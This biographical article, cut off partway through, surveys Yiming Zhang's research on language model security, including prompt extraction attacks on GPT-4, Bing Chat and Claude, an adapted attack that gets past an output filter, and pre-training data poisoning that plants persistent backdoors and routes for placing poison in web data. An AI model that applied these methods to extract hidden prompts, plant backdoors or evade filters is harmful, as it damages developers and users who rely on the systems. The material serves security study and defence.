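# Yiming Zhang, language model security researcher at Carnegie Mellon: career and main work

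## From Chicago to Carnegie Mellon: education and first papers, 2022–2023

Yiming Zhang studies natural language processing and the security of AI systems. His doctoral work is at Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh. He is best known for two lines of research on language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. One measured how easily an outsider can recover the hidden instructions that a developer gives a model. The other showed that a small amount of text planted in a model's training data can leave effects that survive later safety training. Earlier, he worked with Chenhao Tan at the University of Chicago on defending models against misleading text and on how a few examples change a model's answers.

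Little public information is available about Zhang's education. He and Tan both listed Chicago as their affiliation on two 2022 papers, *Learning to Ignore Adversarial Attacks* (with Yangqiaoyu Zhou and Samuel Carton) and *Active Example Selection for In-Context Learning* (with Shi Feng), and Zhang still listed it in a February 2023 revision of the paper on attacks. These affiliations don't establish what degree he took at Chicago or when. He also had an affiliation with Meta in 2024. His latest confirmed position is as a Ph.D. student in Carnegie Mellon's Language Technologies Institute, advised by Daphne Ippolito, according to *Meet Allie, the AI-powered chess bot*, a press release of 15 August 2025 about a chess program he built. Ippolito is an assistant professor there and a senior research scientist at Google DeepMind, and her interests include the privacy and security of language models,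 according to *Daphne Ippolito*, a profile by the research funder Schmidt Sciences.

The computer science bibliography dblp files him as *Yiming Zhang 0022* and lists thirty other researchers with the same name. Some work on similar subjects, including a doctoral student in China who studies the trustworthy use of language models and whose homepage is also titled *Yiming Zhang*. The ACL Anthology, the main archive of papers in the field, has a *Yiming Zhang* page for a 2026 paper by that student and his two advisers, and labels the Pittsburgh researcher "Yiming Zhang (CMU)". As of August 2025, his dblp entry included the Chicago papers and the chess program but not the work on hidden prompts and poisoned data for which he is best known. Checking co-authors and affiliations is therefore more reliable than using any single list.

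### How a language model is made, and what a prompt is

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are usually words or parts of words, and predicts which token comes next. Developers build a chatbot's model in stages. In pre-training, the first and by far the largest stage, they have the model predict each next token in a huge body of text, mostly from the web, and adjust its internal numbers (its weights) to make the actual next token more likely. The resulting model can continue almost any text, but it has no particular tendency to be helpful and may continue a question with more questions.

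Post-training turns the pre-trained model into an assistant. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), developers train the model to imitate example answers, still using next-token prediction but on a much smaller and more carefully chosen set of texts. Direct preference optimization (DPO) uses pairs of answers to the same request, one preferred and one rejected. It trains the model to make the preferred answer more likely relative to the rejected one. Both changes are measured against a frozen copy of the starting model, which discourages the new model from drifting far from it. Zhang's later work returned to the question of whether post-training can undo something that went wrong in pre-training, which became central to it.

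A prompt is the text a model receives before it starts to write. It includes the user's question, any earlier conversation, and often instructions from the developer at the start. Because prompts steer the output without changing the model's weights, they are easy to write and valuable to steal, and anyone who can insert text into a model's input has some influence over the answer.

### Learning to ignore an attacker's text

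*Learning to Ignore Adversarial Attacks* deals with a simple version of that last problem. The paper appeared in May 2022, and Zhang and colleagues presented it a year later at the EACL conference in Dubrovnik. The models were BERT and RoBERTa, pre-trained models from 2018 and 2019 that researchers fine-tuned for each task, mostly to classify or mark up text. The attack was AddSent, which Robin Jia and Percy Liang devised in 2017 for reading-comprehension tests.

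AddSent starts from the question or claim that the model must check against a passage. It swaps names and numbers for similar ones and replaces nouns and adjectives with their opposites. It then uses about fifty grammatical rules to turn the result into a statement and inserts it at a random point in the passage. For example, a claim that FC Bayern Munich was founded in 2000 becomes "DYNAMO Leverkusen Cologne was founded in 1998." A human reader would ignore this sentence because it isn't about Bayern, but its wording and structure resemble the claim's, and adding such sentences lowered the models' accuracy.

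The usual defence was to add attacked passages to the training data and hope that the model would work out what to disregard. Zhang and colleagues trained for this directly. They used a rationale model, a design from 2016 whose original purpose was to make predictions easier to explain. It has two parts. An extractor *g* reads the input *x* and marks each token as keep or drop, which gives a mask r̂. A predictor *f* then sees only the kept tokens and produces the answer ŷ. Training minimises the sum

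L(ŷ, y) + λ₁ L(r̂, r) + λ₂ ‖r̂‖

where L is cross-entropy, a standard measure of prediction error. The first term penalises wrong answers, the second penalises a mask that differs from a target mask *r*, and the third penalises keeping too much; λ₁ and λ₂ set the balance. The new step was the choice of target. Since the researchers had inserted the attack sentences themselves, they knew where these were, and could set *r* to "drop" on exactly those tokens and "keep" on everything else.

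They tested this on three datasets. In MultiRC, the model judges whether a proposed answer to a question about a passage is correct. In FEVER, it judges whether a passage supports a factual claim, and in SQuAD, it marks the words that answer a question. The SQuAD attacks were the hardest test in one respect, because human workers had rewritten them and the models had trained only on machine-made ones. Scores are accuracy for MultiRC and FEVER, and F1, which measures overlap with the correct answer, for SQuAD.

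| Model and dataset | No defence, clean text | No defence, attacked | Attacked examples in training | Rationale model, attacked | Attack tokens kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, MultiRC | 68.6 | 62.6 | 61.6 | 66.2 | 1.4% |
| BERT, FEVER | 88.2 | 78.9 | 84.8 | 87.7 | 0.2% |
| BERT, SQuAD | 86.4 | 62.8 | 80.4 | 83.1 | 27.8% |
| RoBERTa, MultiRC | 82.6 | 76.5 | 82.9 | 85.1 | 6.0% |
| RoBERTa, FEVER | 93.5 | 83.0 | 92.7 | 93.4 | 0.9% |
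| RoBERTa, SQuAD | 93.2 | 81.0 | 90.4 | 91.4 | 16.1% |

The extractor removed well over 90% of attack tokens on MultiRC and FEVER, and between 72% and 84% on SQuAD's human-written attacks. The gain over an undefended model averages 10.4 points, which the paper's abstract rounds to 10%. About eight of those points come from training on attacked examples. The extractor adds 2.4 points on average and helped in all six cases, though it added less than one point for RoBERTa on FEVER, where there was almost nothing left to recover. It also beat a model trained on ten attacked copies of every example instead of one, so more data alone does not explain the advantage.

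MultiRC and FEVER include human explanations, in which people have highlighted the words that matter in a passage. In a side result, extractors trained only on these highlights surprisingly favored the irrelevant attack sentences, keeping 60% to 92% of the attack tokens and less than a fifth of the rest. The researchers argue persuasively that this happens because people highlight the words most closely related to the question, and AddSent produces text that closely resembles the question. Combining the highlights with attack examples gave a clear benefit only for BERT on MultiRC.

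The defence assumes that the defender knows the type of attack and can label its position during training. Zhang and colleagues acknowledged this and noted that their design would need real changes to handle an attacker who deletes or alters words. The extractor's selection is also arguably not much of a "rationale", since it kept 96% or more of the ordinary text and in effect worked as a detector for one kind of sentence. At about the same time, Chen, He and colleagues (2022) reached a similar view of the general approach in *Can Rationalization Improve Robustness?* They found that rationale models showed promise against added text, but that supervising the rationales did not guarantee robustness. *Adversarial Attack for Explanation Robustness of Rationalization Models* (2024) later described attacks that change which words a model selects without changing its final answer. Neither stronger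 encoders nor training on human highlights prevented the damage.

### Choosing the examples in a prompt

The second Chicago project changed only the prompt, not the model's weights. OpenAI's GPT-3, released in 2020, had popularized in-context learning, in which the user puts a few solved examples in the prompt and the model continues the pattern. In *What Makes Good In-Context Examples for GPT-3?*, Liu, Shen and colleagues (2021) illustrate this with a prompt containing three worked examples followed by the word "mountain", which GPT-3 must translate into German. They also found that GPT-3's results varied a good deal with the examples chosen. Other researchers had suggested that the choice mattered less than it seemed, and that putting the same examples in a better order or correcting the model's bias towards certain labels would remove most of the variation.

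In their paper, presented at the EMNLP conference in 2022, Zhang and colleagues tested this on four classification tasks: sorting news by topic (AGNews), judging the sentiment of product and film reviews (Amazon and SST-2), and sorting questions by type (TREC). They drew thirty random sets of four examples for each task and gave them to GPT-2, a small public model with 345 million parameters. On every task, the best and worst sets differed in accuracy by more than 30 percentage points. The worst set on TREC gave 10% accuracy, below the 16.7% expected from guessing among six labels.

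Reordering helped on average but did not remove the spread. Even with the best of the 24 possible orders for each set, accuracy on AGNews ranged from 32.7% to 79.6%, so some sets of examples were bad in any order. The bias correction, known as calibration, feeds the model an empty input such as "N/A" and adjusts its label probabilities until it favours no label. For GPT-2, this raised average accuracy on three of the four tasks but left the spread about as wide as before.

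So the researchers tried to learn which examples to pick. Testing every possible prompt is out of the question, because the number of combinations grows exponentially. They treated the task as a sequence of decisions instead: look at a pool of unlabelled examples, choose one, obtain its correct label, add the pair to the prompt, and repeat up to four times. In the language of reinforcement learning, where a program learns from rewards which actions to take, the state *s* is the prompt so far and the action *a* is the next example. The reward is the improvement in accuracy that the new example brings,

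r(s, a) = f(s + a) − f(s)

where *f* is the model's accuracy on a set of labelled test items. Adding up these rewards cancels all the intermediate terms and leaves the accuracy of the finished prompt minus the accuracy with no examples at all. A program that maximises the total reward therefore maximises final accuracy, and gets feedback at every step on the way.

Zhang and colleagues trained a policy, or learned rule for choosing examples, using Q-learning, which estimates the total reward that will follow each action in a given state if later choices are as good as possible. They trained it on 2,000 randomly built prompts per task, using a variant of Q-learning that guards against overrating choices absent from the data. The policy's only inputs were the number of examples already in the prompt, the label probabilities GPT-2 assigned to the candidate text, and the uncertainty of those probabilities.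 These inputs limited what the policy could learn about any one task, but they allowed the researchers to apply it to tasks and models it had not been trained on.

On tasks that the policy had trained on, average accuracy rose from 59.6% with random examples to 71.4%. In the more interesting test, the policy trained on three tasks and was applied to the fourth. It averaged 65.4% when choosing from a pool of 1,000 examples, the 5.8-point gain over random examples reported in the paper's abstract. But the best existing reordering method had already reached 63.5%, and on SST-2 the learned policy did worse than random choice, at 61.9% against 66.2%. Given five runs per task and wide margins of error, the results are decent evidence that something about good examples carries over between tasks, but weak evidence that the method is useful in practice.

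The sets of examples that worked well were often odd. On Amazon reviews, four positive examples gave 87.8% accuracy, while two positive and two negative gave 83.3%. On TREC, GPT-2 did best when the prompt showed exactly two of the six labels.

The gain nearly vanished on GPT-3. It was about 1% on Ada, a small version, and results were mixed on the larger Babbage and Curie. The researchers saw this as a sign of abilities that emerge as models grow. One result gave them some support, as calibration sharply reduced the spread between example sets on Babbage, leaving less room for better selection to help. But cost had kept them from training a policy on GPT-3, so every GPT-3 result came from a policy, or a set of examples, fitted to GPT-2. The experiment therefore cannot show whether the choice of examples matters less for larger models or whether choices fitted to GPT-2 don't transfer to GPT-3.

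In 2023 Alexander Scarlatos and Andrew Lan published RetICL, which, like the Chicago paper, uses reinforcement learning to pick examples one after another. *In-Context Learning Demonstration Selection via Influence Analysis* (2024) cites both. By September 2026 researchers had extended this work to systems that learn from rewards within the prompt, the subject of *Downstream-Aware Context Selection for Online In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2026). The 2022 results come from models that hardly anyone now uses.

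Zhang's other Chicago collaborations were also about explanations. dblp lists him as a co-author of two papers from 2023. *FLamE*, with Zhou and Tan, is about learning from explanations in ordinary language when there are few examples. *Selective Explanations*, with Vivian Lai, Chacha Chen, Q. Vera Liao and Tan, is about using human input to bring an AI system's explanations closer to what people want. Lai later worked with him on the chess program.

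## Measuring whether hidden prompts stay secret, 2023–2024

At Carnegie Mellon, Zhang moved from studying how to choose the examples in a prompt to studying whether developers can keep their prompts hidden. These hidden instructions are called the system prompt, and recovering them by querying the model is called prompt extraction.

Companies had a commercial reason to hide their prompts. Many products run on a language model that rivals can also rent or download, so the prompt may be most of what sets a product apart, and anyone who has it can nearly copy the product. On Poe, a site that hosts chatbots by outside developers, 55% of 7,165 applications kept their system prompts confidential, according to *PLeak* (2024). People also bought and sold prompts on marketplaces such as PromptBase. According to *Data Security in Large Language Models* (2025), a leaked prompt is a loss of intellectual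 property and also helps an attacker plan the next attack.

By mid-2023, many prompt leaks had been reported. In December 2022 the writer swyx had recovered the prompts behind Notion's new AI features. The software developer Simon Willison (2022) quoted swyx's conclusion that "Prompts are like clientside JavaScript", which is code that a website sends to visitors' browsers, where anyone can read it. A Twitter user then posted what looked like the prompts of Microsoft's Bing Chat and GitHub Copilot Chat. But outsiders could rarely check these prompts against the real text, and a language model can easily invent a believable one.

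Zhang and his adviser, Ippolito, set out to measure whether hidden prompts stay secret instead of relying on anecdotes. They posted the first version of their paper in July 2023 as *Prompts Should not be Seen as Secrets*. Nicholas Carlini, a security researcher then at Google DeepMind, later joined as a co-author, and the paper became *Effective Prompt Extraction from Language Models* (Zhang, Carlini and Ippolito, 2023). Carlini is known for extracting training data from language models and for breaking other people's defences, and he went on to work with Zhang on poisoned training data. The results below come from the paper's final version, dated August 2024.

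The paper's first title advised developers not to treat prompts as secrets, and the conclusion of the final version still says that "prompts are not secrets". According to the paper, an outsider with ordinary access can recover most prompts for less than a dollar each and can usually tell when a guess is right. Telling the model to keep its prompt secret does not prevent this, and neither does checking its output for the prompt, at least when the model is capable. Developers should therefore assume that determined users can read their prompts.

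### How the measurement worked

The researchers describe a service as a function that combines a secret prompt *p* with a user's query *q* and returns the model's output:

f_p(q) = LM(p, q)

The attacker sends at most about 100 queries, each in a fresh conversation, and uses the replies to produce a guess *g* at the prompt. They can see only the text of the replies, not the model's weights or the probabilities it assigns to tokens.

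The researchers set the hidden prompts themselves, as a developer would, so that they could check each guess against the true text. They took 500 prompts from Unnatural Instructions, a collection of task descriptions that a language model wrote after seeing human examples. Another 200 were opening messages from ShareGPT, a site where people posted their ChatGPT conversations. The other 153 came from Awesome-ChatGPT-Prompts, a public list of instructions that give a model a role, such as food critic. Only this last set closely resembles the system prompts of real products.

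For the attack, the researchers wrote five short requests for the hidden text and had GPT-4 paraphrase them into 100 more. They sent all 105 to every model except GPT-4. To save money, they sent GPT-4 only the 15 that had worked best in development.

They scored each guess in two ways. An exact match requires every sentence of the true prompt to appear word for word somewhere in the guess. Checking sentence by sentence allows for a model's habit of adding an introduction or numbering the lines. An approximate match requires

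|LCS(p, g)| / |p| ≥ 0.9

where LCS is the longest common subsequence, the longest series of tokens that occurs in both texts in the same order, with gaps allowed. In other words, the guess must contain at least 90% of the prompt's tokens in order.

The looser score accepts guesses that differ trivially from the real prompt, but it also accepts some with differences that matter. One test prompt told the model to label a number "Good" if it was greater than or equal to 0.5. A guess that left out "or equal to" still scored 90.9% and counted as a success, although it gives the wrong label at exactly 0.5.

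A real attacker has no true prompt to compare with, so the researchers also needed a way to recognise a good guess without one. They reasoned that a model's inventions should vary from one attempt to the next, while the real prompt should keep coming back. They fine-tuned DeBERTa, a relative of the BERT model from Zhang's Chicago work, on 16,000 extractions from a separate set of development prompts. DeBERTa receives one candidate *eᵢ* followed by the other extractions of the same prompt, and predicts what share of the true prompt's tokens the candidate contains. Because the order of the others is arbitrary, the final estimate is an average over different orders π:

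P(eᵢ) = E_π[ f(eᵢ | π(e_{j≠i})) ]

The researchers approximated this average with eight random orders. The attack outputs the candidate with the highest P and treats it as a confident guess if P is above 90%.

### Success rates

The 11 models came from four families. OpenAI made GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and Meta made Llama-2-chat. University researchers made Alpaca and Vicuna by further training Meta's Llama models to follow instructions. In the names below, "7B" means seven billion parameters. The figures are percentages of prompts recovered, and the averages weight each source equally.

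| Model | Unnatural Instructions, approximate | ShareGPT, approximate | Awesome-ChatGPT-Prompts, approximate | Average, approximate | Average, exact |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca-7B | 53.6 | 72.4 | 77.8 | 67.9 | 48.7 |
| Vicuna 1.3-7B | 97.8 | 87.6 | 98.0 | 94.5 | 68.0 |
| Vicuna 1.5-7B | 96.6 | 73.0 | 81.0 | 83.5 | 53.8 |
| Vicuna 1.3-13B | 94.2 | 87.6 | 98.0 | 93.3 | 74.1 |
| Vicuna 1.5-13B | 98.6 | 87.2 | 96.7 | 94.2 | 42.5 |
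| Vicuna 1.3-33B | 97.8 | 85.4 | 97.4 | 93.5 | 69.0 |
| Llama-2-chat-7B | 99.4 | 85.2 | 76.5 | 87.0 | 44.6 |
| Llama-2-chat-13B | 99.8 | 89.4 | 87.6 | 92.3 | 51.5 |
| Llama-2-chat-70B | 99.8 | 91.8 | 94.1 | 95.2 | 59.6 |
| GPT-3.5 | 95.8 | 85.6 | 81.0 | 87.5 | 46.7 |
| GPT-4 | 76.2 | 87.6 | 94.1 | 86.0 | 63.3 |

Llama-2-chat, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 used input formats that marked where the developer's instructions ended and the user's message began. In principle, this allowed the models to tell the two apart, but it did not keep the instructions secret.

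When the confidence estimate P was above 90%, more than 90% of guesses were real successes on all three sources, for every model in the paper's main comparison except Alpaca-7B, where the figure was 80%. This is arguably the paper's most important result, because an attacker can use the estimate to sort real prompts from invented ones. The researchers also tried to identify the model behind a service by giving the recovered prompt to several candidate models and comparing their outputs with the service's. With six candidates and 60 test services, they were right 71.7% of the time, compared with about 17% for random guessing.

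Zhang and colleagues suggest that more capable models leak hidden prompts somewhat more, but the evidence is thin. The correlation between leakage and scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, was 0.28, which is very weak for 11 models from four families. GPT-4's result is also hard to compare with the others because it was tested with far fewer queries.

### Commercial services and an output filter

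None of the prompts in the controlled test included an instruction to keep the prompt secret. Commercial services did have such defences, so the researchers tried a modified attack on Bard, Bing Chat, ChatGPT and Claude 3. They recovered consistent text from all four, even though Bing Chat's prompt included a rule against discussing its instructions.

The researchers could check only the prompt recovered from Claude 3 Sonnet, because a version of that prompt was public. The recovered text was close to the public version but lacked three sentences and included an extra one. Since repeated attempts gave the same result, the researchers thought it plausible that Anthropic had since updated the prompt. They may well be right, but they were again taking agreement between attempts as evidence that the recovered text was accurate.

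They also tested a filter that returned an empty reply whenever the output shared a run of five words with the prompt. It cut the original attack's success to 0% on the three models they tried, including GPT-4, but was less effective against an attack adapted to it. The adapted attack recovered almost nothing from Alpaca-7B, but it approximately recovered 35% of prompts from Vicuna 1.3-33B and 72% from Llama-2-chat-70B. The researchers attribute this to the larger models being better at following complicated instructions, including an attacker's. These three models differ in training as well as size, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of size.

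### What the result covers, and what a developer should do

The success rates are for short, undefended prompts on models from 2023, with the attacker's text at the end of the conversation. The researchers expected extraction to be harder if a service inserted the user's text into the middle of its instructions. But their crude attack did not adapt to the model's replies, and they regarded their results as a lower bound on what a dedicated attacker could achieve.

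The advice in the first title would hold even if attacks succeeded less than 90% of the time, because an attacker can keep trying and needs only one success to publish a prompt. OWASP, a non-profit foundation that catalogues software security risks, likewise advises developers in *LLM07:2025 System Prompt Leakage* not to treat the system prompt as a secret or a security control. Developers should keep passwords and access keys out of it, and should also enforce important rules in ordinary software outside the model. If a bank's chatbot has a daily transfer limit of $5,000, for instance, the bank's own systems should enforce the limit so that a customer gains nothing by reading the prompt. According to Real Python's *OWASP LLM Top 10*, the 2026 edition of OWASP's list renamed the risk "hidden context exposure" and widened it to any text that users were not meant to see but an attacker can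 read back.

Willison goes further and thinks protecting system prompts isn't worth the effort. He was commenting on output2prompt, a 2024 method that infers a prompt from a service's answers to normal questions, so there is no suspicious query for a filter to catch. His view seems right for passwords and safety rules, but less clearly so for a company that only wants to slow copying, since a defence that stops casual copiers may still be worthwhile.

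### Prompt secrecy in newer models

The models in the table are obsolete, and their success rates don't indicate those of current models. *Understanding and Mitigating Prompt Leaking Attacks in Real-World LLM-Based Applications* (Yang, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) is the closest thing to an update for ordinary applications. It tested 200 applications on each of six commercial platforms, including OpenAI's GPT Store and Poe. Between 81% and 93.5% leaked their prompts, depending on the platform. About 52% of the leaking applications had instructions not to reveal the prompt. About 1.6% exposed access secrets, and one popular travel planner had a working key to a mapping service in its prompt.

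The evidence for the most capable models is more mixed. In *Just Ask*, Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026) had an AI agent question 41 commercial models, including GPT-5.2-Codex and Claude Opus 4.5, and reported success on every one. They counted an attempt as successful if its description was similar to those from other attempts, a much looser standard than Zhang's. Only 2% of the recovered prompts were verbatim, and 68% amounted to a basic identity and generic guidelines about being helpful and harmless, which a model could produce from its training alone. The team also used a programming interface, where the customer normally supplies the system prompt, so it is doubtful that all 41 models had a hidden prompt.

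Their controlled test is better evidence because they wrote the prompts themselves. Across GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4.1 Fast, the recovered text averaged 0.72 in similarity of meaning to the true prompt, where 1 is identical. An instruction not to reveal the prompt lowered this score by only 6%, and a detailed description of known attacks lowered it by 18%. So these models still revealed much of the substance of their prompts, though usually not the wording.

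Longer prompts and less visible output make extraction harder. Li, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting System Prompt of LLM Services in Complex (Agentic) Settings*, found that an existing attack became steadily less effective as prompts grew from about 100 tokens to more than 4,000, and less effective still when the attacker saw only a processed final answer. Their own attack reversed part of this decline.

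They also criticise the kind of token-overlap score Zhang used. In their example, the true prompt tells an agent to access the user's calendar and summarise events, while the "recovered" prompt tells it to refuse to do so. The recovered prompt contains all but one of the true prompt's words in the right order, so it would pass Zhang's 90% test. His exact-match figures avoid this problem, so they are safer to quote.

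Defences have improved, but they usually reduce the quality of ordinary answers. Yang and colleagues compared seven of them on small open models and found that written instructions kept the applications useful but allowed heavy leakage. The strongest defences replaced the written prompt with learned numbers. On Llama-3.1-8B, one of these cut leakage to 1.1 on a ten-point scale, but answer quality fell to 4.4 out of ten, compared with more than 7 under written instructions. The team's own design protected prompts about as well, with a smaller loss of quality.

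Another approach is to train the model to put the developer's instructions above the user's, which the models of 2023 did poorly. *Large-Scale RL Improves Instruction Hierarchy on Frontier LLMs* (2026) treats prompt extraction as one case of conflict between the two. OpenAI reported that such training raised GPT-5 Mini's score from 0.86 to 0.94 on TensorTrust, a test based on attempts to get past a prompt's defences. The model scored 0.99 before this training on a test of guarding a password, which is easier than hiding every rule that shapes an answer.

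*Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks* (Nayan, 2026) presents a defense that looks for suspicious patterns across a series of queries instead of judging each one alone. Against two attacks that adapt to the model's replies, the defense kept exact leakage between 0% and 1% and partial leakage between 1% and 9%. Such a defense might catch Zhang's attack, which uses 105 similar requests, provided the service can tell that the requests come from the same person.

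## Research with Meta in 2024: poisoned training data and retracting unsafe answers

In autumn 2024 Zhang released two papers that list both Carnegie Mellon and Meta as his affiliations but don't give his job title at Meta. In *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024) tested whether text planted in a model's pre-training data can still affect the model after post-training. In *Backtracking Improves Generation Safety*, Zhang, Chi and colleagues (2024) trained models to withdraw an unsafe answer after starting to write it. The Meta researchers Jianfeng Chi and Eric Michael Smith worked on both papers, which appeared at the ICLR conference in 2025.

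Zhang's collaboration with ETH Zurich also began with the poisoning paper. Zhang shared first authorship with Javier Rando, who was then at ETH Zurich and Meta. Florian Tramèr, who leads ETH Zurich's Secure and Private AI Lab, supervised the work with Ippolito and Carlini, Zhang's co-authors on the prompt extraction paper.

### Why poison in pre-training might not last

Data poisoning means placing text in a model's training data to change how the trained model behaves. The attacker often wants to create a backdoor, unwanted behaviour that appears only when the input contains a chosen trigger, such as a rare string of characters. Developers who don't know the trigger are unlikely to find the behaviour in testing.

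Pre-training data is an obvious target for poisoning, because anyone can publish on the web and there is too much text for people to read. But nobody had tested whether the effects would last through post-training. The closest evidence came from *Sleeper Agents*, a 2024 paper led by Evan Hubinger, which found that backdoors could survive safety training. Hubinger's team had created those backdoors by fine-tuning an already pre-trained model on a large amount of malicious text, which few outsiders could do.

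Zhang and colleagues pre-trained their own models, using the design of OLMo, a model whose code and data are public, in five sizes from 604 million to 7 billion parameters. Each model was trained on 100 billion tokens, about 5% of the full OLMo dataset. In the main experiments, 0.1% of those tokens were poisoned and scattered at random through the data. The team then put every model through supervised fine-tuning and direct preference optimization on public datasets meant to make it helpful and safe. They assumed an attacker who knew nothing about the model's design and could not influence post-training.

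### Four attacks, of which three persisted

The researchers called an attack persistent if it had a measurable effect after both supervised fine-tuning (SFT) and direct preference optimization (DPO), compared with an unpoisoned model. An attack can meet this fairly weak standard without working reliably.

The denial-of-service attack was meant to make the model write gibberish whenever the trigger was present. The researchers counted an answer as gibberish if its perplexity was above 100, which roughly means that a second model gave the average token a probability below 1%. Poisoned models produced gibberish for up to 100% of prompts with the trigger. Without it, their answers were no more likely to be gibberish than those of clean models, so ordinary testing would not have revealed the problem.

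Context extraction was meant to make the model repeat its prompt, including any hidden instructions. The team scored leaks by the longest common subsequence, as in Zhang's earlier prompt extraction paper, and compared the backdoor with that paper's handwritten requests sent to clean models. The backdoor leaked slightly less than the handwritten requests on the smallest model and more on the larger ones. Its advantage grew when the attacker could try several times.

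Belief manipulation needed no trigger, so it could affect anyone who asked about the chosen subject. The researchers picked 50 pairs of products and 50 factual comparisons, and tried to make the model favour one side of each, always the wrong one for the factual comparisons. They then tested whether the models gave a higher probability to the attacker's answer on questions that were not in the poisoned data. Poisoned models favoured the attacker's answers on both kinds of question. One 7-billion-parameter model wrote that Texas is slightly smaller than California.

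The jailbreaking attack, which was meant to make the model comply with harmful requests when the trigger was present, failed. The researchers found no consistent sign that poisoned models gave more unsafe answers than clean ones. The trigger still changed the output, which often became incoherent, so post-training had not removed every trace of the poison. The researchers suggest that their models may have been too weak to learn something as complicated as a coherent answer to a harmful request, in which case a more capable model might learn it. For that reason, the failure probably shouldn't be treated as evidence that safety training works against such backdoors in general.

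### How much poison is enough

In a dataset of one trillion tokens, 0.1% is one billion tokens, a great deal of text for an attacker to plant, so the researchers repeated their strongest attack, denial of service, with less poison. It worked about as well at 0.01% as at 0.1%, and it clearly persisted at 0.001%, or ten million tokens in a trillion. They also tried 0.0001% but did not report clear persistence at that rate. They did not test the other attacks at these lower rates.

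A year later, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) argued in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* that the threat should not be measured as a percentage of the training data. Rando and Carlini worked on this paper too, with researchers from the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute. The team pre-trained models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters and gave larger models more text, as developers normally do, so the largest was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For a version of Zhang's denial-of-service attack, 250 poisoned documents were enough at every size, but 100 were not.

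Those 250 documents contain about 420,000 tokens. They made up 0.0035% of the training data for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest, yet worked about equally well on both. If attackers needed a fixed percentage, they would have to plant more text as datasets grew, and the largest models would be the best protected. With a fixed count, they can plant the same amount of text for a larger dataset and have more places on the web to put it. In a trillion-token dataset, a poisoning rate of 0.001% would require about 24 times as many tokens as Souly's 250 documents contain.

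Zhang's experiment could not have shown whether poisoning requires a fixed percentage of the training data or a fixed number of poisoned documents, because every model trained on the same 100 billion tokens. At that size, 0.001% is one million tokens and 0.0001% is 100,000. The amount of poisoned data that worked in Souly's experiment lies between the two, so the results are reasonably consistent, although the two teams used documents of different lengths.

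Souly and colleagues tested their models straight after pre-training and acknowledged that they had not assessed whether the backdoors would survive realistic post-training. They also found that further pre-training on clean text gradually weakened a different backdoor that made a model switch from English to German. Zhang's team did test whether backdoors survived post-training, but used more poisoned data. Neither experiment establishes that 250 documents can put a lasting backdoor in a finished chatbot.

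*Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) came closer to testing this. It lists a Yiming Zhang at Anthropic as one of three joint advisers, with Rando and Matthew Jagielski, and Carlini is a co-author. Given those names, he is almost certainly the same Zhang, which suggests that he had joined Anthropic by October 2026.

The team studied agents, models that act on a computer, and a backdoor that makes the agent issue a command chosen by the attacker. They pre-trained models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, then applied supervised fine-tuning, direct preference optimization and reinforcement learning. With 0.1% of the training data poisoned, the largest model issued the command at least once in 32 attempts on 10.5% of prompts with one kind of trigger and 92.7% with another. The attack became more effective as models grew. With the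 weaker trigger and only 2,500 poisoned documents, the figure was 1.4% in a single training run, so a backdoor from a few thousand documents can survive the later training stages, but it rarely worked.

### Whether an outsider's text reaches the training data

In all these experiments, the researchers put the poison directly into the training data. A real attacker would have to get it there through the web. Zhang and colleagues thought this was practical, and cited an estimate by Carlini and Tramèr that an attacker could alter 6.5% of Wikipedia when its contents are copied for public release. Wikipedia supplied 4.3% of the OLMo data, so an attacker could poison about 0.27% of the dataset through Wikipedia alone.

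That calculation depends heavily on the dataset. Wikipedia makes up only 0.067% of the documents in Dolma 3, a newer dataset for the OLMo models, according to Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*. They looked instead at public comment sections, which appear on many kinds of site. To avoid harming real sites, they replaced comments in saved copies of web pages with their own text and ran the pages through the software used to prepare Dolma 3. They estimated the chance that a planted comment reaches the training data by multiplying three probabilities:

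P(included) = P(page has comments) × P(comment survives text extraction) × P(page survives filtering)

The values were 3.4%, 71.9% and 5.5%, which multiply to about 0.13%. At that rate, an attacker would need to try roughly 190,000 pages to get 250 documents into the data, which the researchers consider feasible with automated posting. The true number is probably higher, because their estimate treats every page with comments as open to the attacker, although many sites have defences against bots that a saved copy doesn't show. The estimate also covers only one developer's filters.

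Developers sometimes have a language model rewrite web text before training on it. In the researchers' tests, this removed the signal from denial-of-service poison but preserved about two-thirds of the claims meant to manipulate beliefs. Denial-of-service poison, which worked in the smallest amounts in Zhang's experiments, may therefore be among the easiest to remove.

Graf and colleagues then pre-trained models of 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters on data that included poisoned text favouring one company over a rival. They reused pairs from Zhang's belief-manipulation test. When 0.1% of the data was poisoned, the pre-trained models chose the favoured company 19 to 21 percentage points more often than clean models did. After supervised fine-tuning, the difference fell to 7.4 points for the smallest model and 2.6 for the largest.

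This seems to conflict with Hu's finding that larger models are more vulnerable, but the two teams tested different behaviours, and Graf's test had only three pairs of companies with 20 questions each. A hundredth of the poison had nearly the same effect on the largest model after SFT (2.3 points), so the remaining effect may be mostly noise. Zhang's results don't resolve this, because he saw vulnerability clearly increase with model size only for context extraction.

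Developers could reduce the risk by filtering comments separately from the rest of a page, or by treating new comments with more suspicion. For agents, Hu's team favours checking commands before they run and limiting what the agent may do, because no filter can guarantee clean data.

### Teaching a model to take back an answer

The second Meta paper dealt with a different weakness in post-training. A language model normally cannot delete what it has written. If it begins a harmful answer, the text it has already written makes further harmful text likely. Attackers exploit this by getting the model to start with a phrase such as "Sure, I'm happy to help with that."

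Most safety training is meant to stop a model from starting an unsafe answer. Zhang and colleagues thought that a model might recognise an unsafe answer more easily after writing part of it. They gave the model a token, RESET, that means "discard this and start again". When the model produces RESET, the service shows the user only what follows. The discarded text stays in the model's context while it writes the new answer, which may help it avoid the same mistake. The design assumes one reset per answer.

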